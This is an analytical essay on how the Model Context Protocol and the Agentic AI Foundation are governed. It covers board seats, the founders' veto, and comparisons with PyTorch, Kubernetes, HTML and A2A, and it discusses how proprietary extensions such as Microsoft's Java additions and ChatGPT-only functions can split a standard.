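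### Elections and removable leaders

Two other projects under the Linux Foundation give their contributors or maintainers more power over the people in charge than MCP does. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, has a seven-member steering committee that active contributors elect for two-year terms. PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, is closer to MCP because it has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

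Soria Parra's 2025 proposal named PyTorch as an inspiration, but MCP's rules don't include that power of removal. The governance page also lists the programming language Python as a model, but Python's rules differ from MCP's too. In 2018 Python's creator gave up the role of "benevolent dictator for life", the term MCP uses for its Lead Maintainers. Since 2019 an elected council of five has led Python, and no more than two of its members may work for the same employer.

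The comparison with MCP is imperfect because these are all software projects and MCP is a protocol. A company that dislikes a new version of PyTorch can keep using the old one on its own computers, but if it ignores a new version of a protocol, it may eventually be unable to connect to everybody else. The people affected by MCP therefore arguably have more reason to want some say over its leaders.

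### Legitimacy and speed

Bucknall and colleagues argue for wider participation because of what MCP may become. Its own stewards have described it as becoming critical infrastructure for AI. If they are right, its design will affect many people who never contribute to it, giving them a legitimate interest in how it is run. Yet the present leaders' authority would rest mainly on how fast others adopted the protocol. Those leaders could steer it towards their employer's models, block a feature that helped a competitor, or refuse a security measure their employer didn't want.

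The paper doesn't accuse anyone of having done this. It objects to how the maintainers make decisions and to the lack of any way to hold them accountable, but it doesn't judge whether MCP's decisions have served users well. A reader who cares only about results could accept all its facts and still be content with the current arrangement.

The main argument for giving a few people final authority is that they can keep a fast-changing design coherent. The history of MCP's login system partly supports this. In March 2025 the maintainers added an optional way for servers to check who was connecting, but it relied on a registration method that many server developers lacked the expertise to build correctly. One study found flaws in how 96.6% of the servers it tested implemented that method. By November 2025 the specification had switched to a different method and kept the old one only as a fallback,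 a quick change for a standard. Bucknall and colleagues themselves acknowledge that concentrated authority might be good for security, because leaders can prioritize protective features.

Coherence is a good argument for a small group with someone able to break deadlocks, but a much weaker one for lifetime appointments or for letting only the Lead Maintainers propose changes to the rules. PyTorch has a single leader whom others can remove, and the IETF's leaders can make long-term plans without holding office for life. If rapid growth were the reason for MCP's structure, the maintainers could have given the structure an end date, but none of the project's governance rules expires. At the roundtable in April 2026, Soria Parra told the Agentic AI Foundation's audience that the project's governance had changed little since the transfer. Soria Parra also described the project as "very bottoms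 up" and valued the closer contact with business users that the foundation had brought.

### How browser makers took over HTML

Formal authority over a specification gives an organization little control if the companies that build the main products stop following the specification. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which had published HTML since the 1990s, learned this from browser makers. In the early 2000s it planned to replace HTML with stricter languages based on the XML format. One of them, XHTML 2, was incompatible with existing web pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but the participants rejected the idea.

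Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group, the WHATWG, and began writing a new HTML specification. For years one editor, Ian Hickson, had the final say over the text, much as the Lead Maintainers do in MCP. The W3C returned to HTML in 2007 and used the WHATWG's draft as its starting point. In 2009 it gave up on XHTML 2.

The two organisations later split again because the W3C wanted finished, numbered versions, while the WHATWG preferred one text that its editors would update continuously. The W3C published HTML5 in 2014, and for several years web developers had two official descriptions of HTML that differed in places. Browser makers generally worked from the WHATWG's version, and in May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a competing one. It now endorses snapshots of the WHATWG's text. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up the WHATWG's steering group.

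The takeover probably helped compatibility more than it hurt it. Earlier HTML specifications had mostly described correct pages, but many real pages contained errors. Each browser guessed in its own way what the author meant, so the same page could look different in two browsers. The WHATWG specified in detail how a browser should read any page, including a broken one, and the major browsers adopted those rules. Browser developers were well placed to write them because they knew what existing pages depended on. The years with two competing specifications harmed compatibility, though the browser makers' preference for one of them limited the damage.

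The change also made HTML depend more openly on a few companies. Anyone can propose a feature to the WHATWG, but it normally needs support from the makers of at least two browser engines to enter the standard. The makers of the leading AI assistants have similar power over MCP. Even if MCP's contributors elected every maintainer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could still leave an adopted feature out of their products.

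## What changes when a company gives its protocol to a foundation

Anthropic gave MCP away in December 2025 but still leads it. The Linux Foundation now holds the protocol's trademark and provides its legal home. The board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), where Anthropic has one of nine seats, controls the budget. But the maintainers who decide what goes into the specification kept their positions. Anthropic also gained a veto over changes to the AAIF's charter for the foundation's first three years.

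### What passes to the foundation and what stays

In October 2026 Anthropic gave the AAIF a second standard, Agent Skills, a format for folders of instructions that teach an agent a particular task. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) lists what the gift included: the name and logo, the web domain, and the organisation account on GitHub, where developers work on the text. Whoever owns the name can object when an incompatible product uses it, and whoever owns the GitHub account can decide who edits the official version.

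MCP's trademark also moved to the Linux Foundation, which told The Stack that it holds the trademarks for the AAIF's projects and that no single member can steer those projects. Model Context Protocol explained at the time that the AAIF's board would be responsible for budgets, membership, strategic investments and the approval of new projects. The AAIF also runs the conferences. Obot.ai, one of its members, donated the MCP Dev Summit to it at the launch. Projects get some services too, including paid GitHub and Cloudflare features.

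Agent Skills, like MCP, keeps its technical decisions within the project. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain it as individuals. Its Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who also leads MCP, and Mahesh Murag. In *Agent Skills*, an article for the AAIF, Jones promises a steering committee drawn from several companies. When the project moved to the foundation, a formal process for proposals was still an item on its suggested roadmap, so it was unclear how the committee and the Lead Maintainers would divide the decisions.

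### A fund inside a trade association

The AAIF is a directed fund, the Linux Foundation's term for a budget with a particular purpose, its own paying members and its own board. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* shows how this arrangement works in a sister fund for x402, a payment protocol. That fund exists to "raise, budget and spend funds" for the protocol, and its board has no say in technical decisions. The Linux Foundation keeps custody of the money and must approve any change to the fund's charter. It charges 9% of the first $1 million the fund takes in each year and 6% of the rest.

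The parent organisation, the Linux Foundation, is a trade association. US tax law places it under section 501(c)(6), along with chambers of commerce and other groups that promote the common interests of an industry. The Apache Software Foundation, which also hosts open-source projects, is a charity under section 501(c)(3) and has to serve a public purpose.

According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, one of the AAIF's aims is to ensure that AI agents develop "in the public interest". A shared protocol probably does serve the public. A trade association can pursue that aim, but its legal form doesn't require it to, and the companies that pay for the AAIF are also the ones that vote.

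The AAIF grew out of a conversation between Block and Anthropic. Block, a payments company, had released an open-source agent called goose in January 2025 and asked the Linux Foundation about a neutral home for it. Anthropic wanted the same for MCP. According to the Linux Foundation's account in The Stack, the two companies decided one joint foundation would be stronger than two separate ones. OpenAI then joined and contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for giving instructions to coding agents.

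### Nine seats for 247 members

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) charges members an annual fee that depends on their tier. The fees below are for existing members of the Linux Foundation. Newcomers pay more because they have to join the Linux Foundation too.

| Tier | Annual fee | Members, August 2026 | Board seats | Technical Committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
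| Gold | $200,000 | about 43 | 1 | 0 |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | about 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Associate | free, for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | about 33 | 0 | 0 |

The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put the August total at 247 members. The count for each tier is the sum of the members reported in successive announcements. For Gold, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) named 18 members at launch, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added 18 in February. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported four more in May, and three joined in August. These sums assume that no member left or changed tier, and together the four tiers come to one fewer than the reported total.

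The eight Platinum members, about 3% of the membership, therefore appoint eight of the nine board members. They are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The 43 Gold members together elect one, and the other roughly 196 organisations have no seat. At list prices, the Gold members pay a total of $8.6 million a year for their one seat, while the Platinum members pay $2.8 million for their eight.

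The imbalance has since grown. By 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members. Seven of the new members joined at the Gold tier, so about 50 companies now share that seat.

A Gold member can't get its own board seat by paying more, because the charter caps Platinum membership at eight and the original eight members still hold every place. Alibaba, for example, develops some of the most widely used open models and donated a project to the AAIF in October, but it shares one board member with Visa, Wells Fargo, IBM, Huawei and dozens of others. Stanford University, the physics laboratory CERN and the US government's standards institute, NIST, joined as Associates, which have no vote.

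The Technical Committee, which consists only of Platinum representatives, reviews applications from new projects. The Agentic AI Foundation tells applicants that a project needs votes from more than half of the whole committee, so at least five of eight, and then the board's approval. Anyone may watch the committee's fortnightly meetings. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works at AWS, describes seven working groups on subjects such as security and agentic commerce. Members of every tier can join these groups and draft proposals for the board and the committee, even if they have no seat on either.

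Some of MCP's maintainers also serve on the foundation's committees, although the two groups are formally separate. Bucknall and colleagues found that one of MCP's two Lead Maintainers chairs the Technical Committee and a Core Maintainer co-chairs it. A third maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. This overlap may help the foundation understand its largest project, but it also means that people with authority over MCP help judge applications from protocols that might compete with it.

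### The three-year veto

The AAIF's charter sets a "startup period" of three years, which runs until about December 2028 if it began with the launch. During this time, Platinum members that have contributed projects to the AAIF can veto amendments to the charter, new rules or policies, a higher cap on Platinum members, and the admission of more projects. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each use this veto alone.

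If the board wanted to give Alibaba a Platinum seat, for instance, it would first have to raise the cap, and OpenAI could refuse. If the makers of a competitor to MCP applied to join, Anthropic could keep them out even if the other seven Platinum members voted in favour. But the veto applies only within the AAIF. The makers of a rejected protocol could ask the Linux Foundation for a separate fund, like the one x402 has, and no member can use a veto in the AAIF's charter to force a feature into MCP or remove one.

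Some protection of this kind can reasonably be defended. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI gave up their projects before they knew how the foundation would develop. The other five Platinum members had contributed no founding project and could have outvoted them on the new rules. A temporary veto assures donors that the terms of the gift won't change straight away. This argument is strongest for amendments to the charter and weaker for the admission of new projects, which take only attention and a share of the budget from the older ones.

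Google probably did not become the AAIF's fourth veto holder when its protocol A2A joined in August 2026. The veto belongs to companies that contributed a project to the AAIF, and Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, before the AAIF existed. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* describes the 2026 step as a move out of the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio. Bucknall and colleagues wrote after that move and count A2A among the AAIF's projects, yet they name only the three original donors as veto holders. Google could still argue that the company behind a project is its contributor, however the project reached the AAIF, but nobody appears to have tested this argument in public.

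Other donors' positions are clearer. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four new projects in October, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI already had a veto. Alibaba and Hugging Face don't gain one, because they aren't Platinum members and, under the AAIF's rules for applicants, donating a project doesn't earn the donor a higher tier or a board seat.

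### How other Linux Foundation funds share out power

The PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) are also Linux Foundation funds. The CNCF hosts Kubernetes and other software for running applications in data centres. The Linux Foundation said the AAIF would have a similar set-up. Bucknall and colleagues compared the three charters and found that the two older ones give smaller members considerably more seats than the AAIF's does. The last two rows of the table below apply each older charter's rules to the AAIF's membership of August 2026.

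| Board seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum members | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Gold members | 1 in total | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Silver members | none | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Others | none | 2 committee chairs and 2 elected developers | 1 Associate member and 1 technical representative |
| Total with the AAIF's members | 9 | 18 | 27 |
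| Platinum share of the total | 89% | 44% | 30% |

Under either of the older charters, the same eight companies would need outside support to win a vote. The gap would narrow if more companies bought Platinum membership, and neither of the older foundations limits how many can. Under CNCF's rules and with this membership, an eleventh Platinum member would restore the majority.

The foundations also choose the members of their technical bodies differently. At CNCF, the board chooses six of the 11 members of the main technical committee. Companies that use the software choose two, project maintainers choose one, and the committee picks the last two. PyTorch's technical council has a representative from each of its projects. The AAIF reserves no seats on its technical committee for projects, although MCP maintainers sit on it as employees of Platinum members.

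CNCF also recognises "end users", companies that run the software internally and don't sell it. They have an advisory body, whose chair sits on the board. A similar body at the AAIF might represent a bank such as Wells Fargo, which wants agents from different suppliers to work together but doesn't sell any. CNCF's charter lists neutrality among its values and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. The AAIF's charter has no section on values, and Bucknall and colleagues found no policy on conflicts of interest. CNCF also sells board seats, so its stated values don't remove the influence of money, but critics can hold the board to them.

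The x402 fund, like the AAIF, caps its top tier, in this case at 20 companies. Bucknall and colleagues describe both the cap and the startup veto as peculiar to the AAIF, but they are wrong about the cap. The x402 fund's rules are looser in other ways. Its board can raise the limit by an ordinary vote, two-thirds of the board can amend the charter if the Linux Foundation agrees, and no donor has a veto. Top-tier companies must also show a substantial investment in the protocol, such as the equivalent of two full-time engineers. The small members share one representative, who must be nominated by a company that has recently contributed technical work. The AAIF's founders could therefore have limited the size of the board without giving three companies a veto over its rules.

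### A2A's two transfers

Google released A2A in April 2025 with the support of more than 50 organisations. In June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, where AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding participants. IBM had released a competing protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol, a month before A2A. In August IBM's team merged it into A2A.

The merger is the clearest example of what a neutral foundation can do. IBM had already placed its own protocol with the Linux Foundation, so neither company had to hand its work to a competitor. IBM also received a seat on A2A's technical steering committee, alongside Google and the other founding companies. If Google had kept A2A, IBM would have had to abandon its protocol for one that Google could change at will. It is hard to know whether IBM would have done so anyway, because its protocol was much less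 popular.

Support continued to grow after the merger. The first stable version of A2A appeared in March 2026, and in April the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported the standard and that Microsoft and AWS had built it into their agent development platforms. An organisation can support the standard without using it. Huawei's phone assistant, however, does use A2A to communicate with agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

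The second transfer, in August 2026, changed much less. A2A already belonged to the Linux Foundation and only moved from one part of it to another. The AAIF's board now handles A2A's funding, and the AAIF hosts both A2A and MCP, which many developers use together. The move came long after Google's competitors had adopted A2A, so it can't be the reason they did.

Google and Anthropic kept different amounts of power after giving A2A and MCP to the same parent organisation, the Linux Foundation. Google has one seat among several large companies on A2A's steering committee, whereas two Anthropic employees have the final say over MCP. A developer who wants to know how far a protocol depends on its inventor will therefore learn more from the project's own rules than from the name of the foundation that hosts it.

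### Kubernetes, Istio and PyTorch

Google has handed over some projects early and others late. It released Kubernetes in 2014 and transferred it to the newly created Cloud Native Computing Foundation the following year. Google sold a hosted version of Kubernetes and competed with AWS and Microsoft, which had much larger cloud businesses. By the end of 2017, both had announced their own hosted Kubernetes services. Customers who had learned Kubernetes on Google's cloud could then take their skills, and much of their set-up, to a competitor.

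The donation was only the first step in moving Kubernetes away from Google. Contributors first elected members of the project's steering committee in 2017. Google still owned the servers on which developers tested and distributed the software, and began to hand over control of them in 2018, with $9 million in credits to pay the bills. By then, a foundation had been the project's official home for three years, but the project had still depended on Google for its daily operation.

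Google waited to give Istio to a foundation. Istio manages traffic between the parts of a large application, and Google started it in 2017 with IBM and the ride-hailing company Lyft. IBM expected it to go to CNCF once mature. In July 2020 Google instead transferred Istio's trademarks to the Open Usage Commons, a new organisation it had helped set up. IBM objected publicly, saying Google had gone back on an agreement. A month later Microsoft announced a competing product, Open Service Mesh, and promised to give it to CNCF.

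Google finally proposed to move Istio to CNCF in April 2022, and CNCF accepted it that September. The following year, the team behind Microsoft's Open Service Mesh closed that project and joined the work on Istio. This fits the idea that large companies hold back from a project that a competitor controls and commit once it has a neutral owner. But Istio also had far more users by then, which gave Microsoft another reason to give up Open Service Mesh.

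The case also shows the limits of a donation. Istio became the leading product of its kind while Google was still withholding it from CNCF, with IBM as a major contributor. Its most important protection against control by Google came in 2020, when its maintainers changed their rules so that no company could win a vote alone or block the rest of the steering committee. When the project joined CNCF two years later, it gained a neutral owner for its name and a place among related projects.

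Researchers tested this more systematically with PyTorch by comparing contributions before and after Meta gave it to the Linux Foundation in September 2022. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2024) found that Meta contributed less after the transfer and other companies contributed more. Most of the increase came from chip makers, whose products are worth more when PyTorch runs well on them. Companies that only build applications with PyTorch didn't noticeably change their behaviour. PyTorch's lead maintainer still worked at Meta after the transfer, which suggests that a change of owner can reassure some companies even if the project's leader stays the same.

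For MCP, the result suggests a fairly narrow effect. The companies that would gain most from extra work on the protocol are probably those whose products depend on its details, such as the makers of competing assistants and the cloud providers that host servers. A company that has written one MCP server to sell train tickets has little reason to start contributing just because the trademark has a new owner.

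### A promise to rivals, or a way to stay ahead

A company that controls a protocol can promise to treat its competitors fairly, but they have no particular reason to believe it. The promise becomes more credible if the company gives up the power to break it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* tells developers that outsiders hesitate to invest in "something a competitor owns" and that neutral governance removes this worry. In Katz and Shapiro's model of networks, this amounts to changing outsiders' expectations.

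Nalley credits the AAIF with an early success of this sort. In January 2026 MCP gained its first official extension, MCP Apps, which lets a server show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and Nalley writes that the move to the foundation made their collaboration possible. The dates count against this, because the two companies had published a joint proposal for the extension in November 2025, before the transfer, and OpenAI had supported MCP since March of that year. They may have known that a transfer was coming, but the largest competitors had adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so the donation is better seen as a reason for them to keep using it than as the reason they adopted it.

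Critics see a different purpose in such gifts. Widder, West and Whittaker, whom Bucknall and colleagues quote, argue that some companies use openness "as a mechanism to entrench dominance". A large company that releases its tools can get outsiders to improve them without pay and to build products compatible with its own, which can let it set the standard for a whole field. A free licence helps the company do this, because it profits from the products and services around the tool.

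Bucknall and colleagues think the donation of MCP deserves scrutiny for similar reasons. Anthropic kept its authority over the design, and the AAIF gave eight large companies nearly all its board seats. The companies that could most easily finance an alternative to MCP are members of the foundation that promotes it. The AAIF can present its decisions as those of 305 organisations, though only a small share of them have a vote. Nalley described the AAIF's task as keeping these technologies from "the proprietary control of a few companies", and in the same article praised the election of a single Gold representative as a step towards inclusive governance.

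The argument about entrenchment fits the AAIF only in part. Widder, West and Whittaker are concerned with the power of large companies over everyone else, while much of the AAIF's role is to divide power among large companies. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each have as many board votes as Anthropic, and all of them benefit if a server works with every assistant. Their rivalry gives users some protection against a protocol designed around one company's models, but less where the eight companies share an interest, such as keeping control of membership fees, admission and the foundation's rules.

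How much a donation reassures someone therefore depends on what they fear. An airline worried that Anthropic might withdraw the MCP name or start charging for its use has a little less reason to worry, because Anthropic no longer owns the name. A small company worried that the next version of the specification will favour the big assistants has gained much less. Anthropic did not promise to share the final say over the design, and at the AAIF a small company would be one of about 200 without a vote.

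Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused these powers, and there is some public evidence of restraint so far. The AAIF grew from three projects to ten in less than a year, although any of the three founding donors could have blocked each addition. It admitted OpenAI's new project, a common format for sending requests to different suppliers' language models, even though Anthropic sells such a model. It also admitted projects from Gold and Silver members. However, none of the additions competes directly with MCP, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to admit a protocol that does.

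## How additions to a standard can split it

A company can change how people use a standard without winning a vote on its text. It can add features to its own product, and if enough developers depend on them, products that follow only the published specification stop working properly.

Suppose train companies sell tickets through AI assistants, using a shared protocol that carries only text. The maker of the largest assistant supports the protocol, then adds its own format for seat maps. Train companies adopt the format because most of their customers use that assistant, and eventually some stop maintaining the plain-text list of seats. A smaller assistant follows the specification exactly, but when its users ask those companies for seats, they get an empty reply and conclude that the assistant is broken. Its maker can try to copy the seat-map format, but the largest assistant's maker can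 change it at any time.

Critics of Microsoft call this sequence "embrace, extend, extinguish". An Intel executive testified in 1998 that a Microsoft manager had used the phrase in a meeting.

A large company can lose less by adding to a standard than by openly cutting off its competitors. In Crémer and colleagues' model of internet backbones, a firm that worsens a connection also makes the service worse for its own customers, whereas the large assistant's customers get a seat map. The assistant's maker may not intend any harm, since the feature can be a real improvement that splits the standard as a side effect.

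### Microsoft's version of Java

Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995 so that programmers could write a program once and run it on any operating system. A compiler translates the program into an intermediate form called bytecode, which a Java virtual machine on each computer translates into instructions for that computer's operating system. Sun published the specifications, but it owned the Java name and required licensees to pass compatibility tests, so Java was less open than MCP is. Microsoft licensed Java from Sun in March 1996.

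Windows ran on more than 90% of Intel-compatible personal computers. Java was a potential threat to it because a program written purely in Java didn't need Windows. In 1998 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly. The district court's findings of fact, published in November 1999, describe how Microsoft made its version of Java incompatible with Sun's.

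Java's own libraries didn't cover everything Windows could do, so Java programs sometimes had to call Windows directly. Sun had a standard method for such calls. Microsoft wrote its own, faster methods and left Sun's out of its virtual machine. Programs that used Microsoft's methods ran only on that virtual machine, which could not run programs that used Sun's. The court found that Microsoft could easily have supported both and that it intended the incompatibility.

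Microsoft also added keywords and compiler instructions to its Java programming tools that worked properly only with its own virtual machine. It turned these additions on by default and didn't warn developers about the consequences. In 1996 a Microsoft employee suggested letting developers use the additions "without ever realizing they are building win32-only java apps", meaning programs that run only on Windows. An internal planning document stated the aim as "Kill cross-platform Java".

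Microsoft distributed its virtual machine with Windows and Internet Explorer. It also gave dozens of software companies early technical information about Windows on condition that they favoured its virtual machine. A correct program that used Sun's method could then fail on the virtual machine many Windows users had.

In June 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft could lawfully build an incompatible Java virtual machine, because it ran programs faster on Windows and did not by itself harm competition. But the court held that Microsoft had broken the law by deceiving developers about its tools, making software companies favour its virtual machine in return for Windows information, and pressing Intel to stop helping Sun. The district court had earlier found that Microsoft greatly impeded Java, but could not determine whether Java would otherwise have weakened Windows by then.

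Sun owned Java and licensed it to Microsoft, so it had a contract it could enforce in court. It would have had no such contract if anyone had been free to implement Java without a licence. Sun sued Microsoft over the licence in October 1997, and in November 1998 a federal court in California ordered Microsoft to support Sun's method for calling the operating system. The companies settled in January 2001, with Microsoft agreeing to pay $20 million.

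### Microsoft's Kerberos extension

In Windows 2000, Microsoft added its own data to Kerberos, a standard developed at MIT that lets a central server confirm a user's identity to other computers on a network. Kerberos messages have a field for authorisation data, and the specification leaves much of its content to implementers. Microsoft used this field to list the groups a user belonged to, which Windows servers needed to decide what the user could open. A Unix Kerberos server could still confirm who the user was, but it didn't supply this list, so it couldn't fully replace a Microsoft server on a Windows network.

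Microsoft published the format in April 2000 under a licence that called it a trade secret and let people study it but not build compatible products, so publication was little use to competitors. When readers of the technology site Slashdot posted the text there, Microsoft demanded its removal. Microsoft later released documentation that others could use, and the free program Samba now supplies the same data.

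### How MCP and A2A handle additions

Before MCP had rules for extensions, developers added custom features through `_meta`, a metadata field in its messages that can hold almost anything, hoping that the program at the other end would recognise them. The July 2026 revision made extensions an official part of the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* says this was done because many optional capabilities had gone into the core, forcing implementers to deal with features they didn't need.

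Each extension now has an identifier that shows who controls it. A company that owns example.com would use a name such as `com.example/my-extension`, while official extensions begin with `io.modelcontextprotocol`. A client lists the extensions it supports in every request, and a server returns its own list when a client asks. If only one side supports an extension, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* requires that side to fall back to the core protocol, or to refuse the request with an error if it can't work without the extension. The official SDKs also leave every extension off until a developer turns it on, whereas a developer using Microsoft's Java tools could adopt an addition without noticing.

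*Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) set out the original rules for official extensions. An extension needed a working implementation in an official SDK and the approval of the Core Maintainers. Its own maintainers could then change it without further approval, because review by the Core Maintainers often took months. Official extensions must use the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may implement them, and participants may develop competing ones.

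Arcade sells software for handling differences between MCP clients, so it had a commercial interest in the issue. It correctly objected that this approval covered only an extension's first version, after which the extension's maintainers could make incompatible changes as often as they liked, even daily.

In autumn 2026 the maintainers adopted rules that deal with much of this objection. An extension now normally starts as Experimental, when anything may change. It must also pass through Beta, which requires the Core Maintainers' approval. During Beta, the extension's maintainers may still make incompatible changes, but they should do so rarely and announce them first. To become Stable, the extension needs a second approved proposal, a conformance test, and two independent implementations, one client and one server, that work together. Changes to a Stable extension take effect only with a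 new revision of the core protocol. Extensions can also move into the core.

No application has to support any extension, however, even a Stable one. In a guide to extensions, Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the core specification "the absolute minimum bar" for interoperability, so developers can count on less when a feature moves out of the core. This happened in July to Tasks, which lets a server work on a long job and report back. A server that uses three extensions may connect to clients with any of 2³ = 8 combinations of support. Its developer has to decide what happens when each extension is missing, but doesn't have to write eight versions.

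A2A works in a similar way. An agent lists its extensions in the description it publishes and can mark an extension as required, so that other agents must support it to work with that agent. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that an A2A extension can add data, requirements, new kinds of request and new stages for a task. It lists four official examples: Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol. Traceability adds identifiers that let an operator follow one job across several agents. A required extension from a widely used agent could split A2A much as Microsoft's keywords split Java, though other developers would see the requirement before connecting.

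### How interactive interfaces became a shared extension

At first, MCP let servers return only text and structured data. A server could send the figures for a bar chart, but each AI application needed its own way to draw it. Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef created MCP-UI, which let servers supply the interface too. Shopify, Hugging Face and others adopted it.

OpenAI then released its own system, the Apps SDK, which *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) described as an open standard built on MCP. OpenAI offered developers access to more than 800 million ChatGPT users. The first apps came from companies such as Spotify, Canva and Zillow. Zillow's app could show homes for sale on a map inside the conversation. OpenAI made the SDK open source and said the apps could run anywhere that adopted the standard. At that point, though, developers who wanted to reach both ChatGPT and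 applications that used MCP-UI had to maintain separate versions or an adapter.

This could have started a split like the one in Java. But six weeks later, in November 2025, maintainers from OpenAI and Anthropic and the creators of MCP-UI proposed a shared extension, MCP Apps. In announcing the extension, Model Context Protocol (2025) warned that incompatible approaches carried "a real risk of ecosystem fragmentation".

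With MCP Apps, a tool's entry includes the address of a web page that the server supplies. The host fetches the page and displays it in a sandboxed frame, which restricts what the page's code can do. The page receives the tool's results and can request calls to other tools through the host, using the same JSON-RPC messages as the rest of MCP. The host can inspect the page before showing it because the server declares it in advance. Under the proposal, servers should also return useful text to applications that can't display the page.

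When MCP Apps became official in January 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed support in Claude, the goose agent and a test version of Visual Studio Code, with ChatGPT to follow that week. The move from OpenAI's own SDK to a shared extension had taken less than four months.

### What is shared and what only ChatGPT has

OpenAI now tells developers to start with MCP Apps, the shared extension, and use OpenAI's own functions only for what it doesn't cover. The division below comes from OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* and *Reference*.

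| Function | Available through |
|---|---|
| Attach an interface to a tool | MCP Apps |
| Pass the tool's input and results to the interface | MCP Apps |
| Call another tool from the interface | MCP Apps |
| Send a follow-up message to the conversation | MCP Apps |
| Choose files from the user's ChatGPT library | ChatGPT only |
| Have the assistant save the interface's state | ChatGPT only |
| Open a pop-up window controlled by the assistant | ChatGPT only |
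| Approve outside sites to which the assistant adds a return link | ChatGPT only |
| Take payment through the assistant's payment sheet | ChatGPT only, in private beta |

The shared functions are enough for the Zillow map or the bar chart. A shop can also take payment without OpenAI's payment sheet by linking to a checkout page on its own site, which OpenAI recommends as the default.

The boundary was less clear in practice at first. In *MCP Apps open standard migration*, a developer writing as Katerina_Kanellopoul in February 2026 described trying to use only the shared standard in ChatGPT. After publication, images and other files failed to load until the developer added an OpenAI-specific setting. The app also lost its earlier results when the user reloaded the page, until they used OpenAI's function for saving state. An OpenAI representative promised to investigate. OpenAI's documentation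 now lists the shared setting as the replacement for the OpenAI-specific one, but the function for saving state remains specific to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* shows ChatGPT becoming more compatible with MCP Apps while also gaining functions of its own. OpenAI added support for MCP Apps in February, adopted the shared MCP Apps style settings in May and deprecated one of its own older fields in July. In March, it also added ChatGPT-specific functions for the ChatGPT file library.

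OpenAI went further in September 2026 with its newest additions, plugin extensions, which Shipper (2026) describes in *Vibe Check* as full apps inside ChatGPT. They can have their own entry in ChatGPT's sidebar, a panel beside the conversation, or a viewer for a particular type of file. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, which gives developers a strong reason to build such an app even if it works nowhere else.

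At the same event, OpenAI announced support for a proposed MCP specification for events, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026). The specification lets a connected app start an automated job in ChatGPT, for example when someone adds a task to a project board. The formal proposal is dated 5 October, a week later, and Model Context Protocol now lists it as final. In this case, OpenAI supported a shared design from the beginning.

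### Telling an experiment from capture

Four questions help to distinguish a useful experiment from an attempt to take over a standard.

| Question | Microsoft's Java additions | MCP Apps | ChatGPT-only functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the addition documented? | Yes, but without a warning that programs might not run elsewhere | Yes, in a public specification | Yes, and OpenAI labels them as specific to ChatGPT |
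| Can others implement it? | Only in part, because calls to Windows had no equivalent on other systems | Yes, and several competitors have | Some of them, but the file library and payment sheet depend on OpenAI's services |
| Does the product still work without it? | Often not | Usually, if the server also returns text | Usually, if the developer provides an alternative |
| Who decides on its adoption? | Microsoft | The Core Maintainers approve it, and each application's maker decides whether to support it | OpenAI |

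Who decides what goes into an addition is a poor guide, on its own, to whether it will split the standard, because most experiments begin with one company or a few people. OpenAI alone decided what went into the Apps SDK in October 2025, and the creators of MCP-UI alone decided what went into their project, yet both led to a shared extension. Whether others can implement the result matters more, because that determines whether a split can be repaired. The licence on Microsoft's Kerberos extension kept others from implementing it, although the format was simple enough to copy.

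A product can also run without an addition but be less useful. Arcade gives the example of a tool that drafts an email and uses MCP Apps to show it to the user, who can correct it before sending. In an application without the extension, the tool still creates the draft, but the user can't see the preview that was supposed to make it trustworthy. MCP recommends that developers provide a text version but can't ensure that it's good. If nearly all of a developer's customers used ChatGPT, the developer would probably neglect the text version first.

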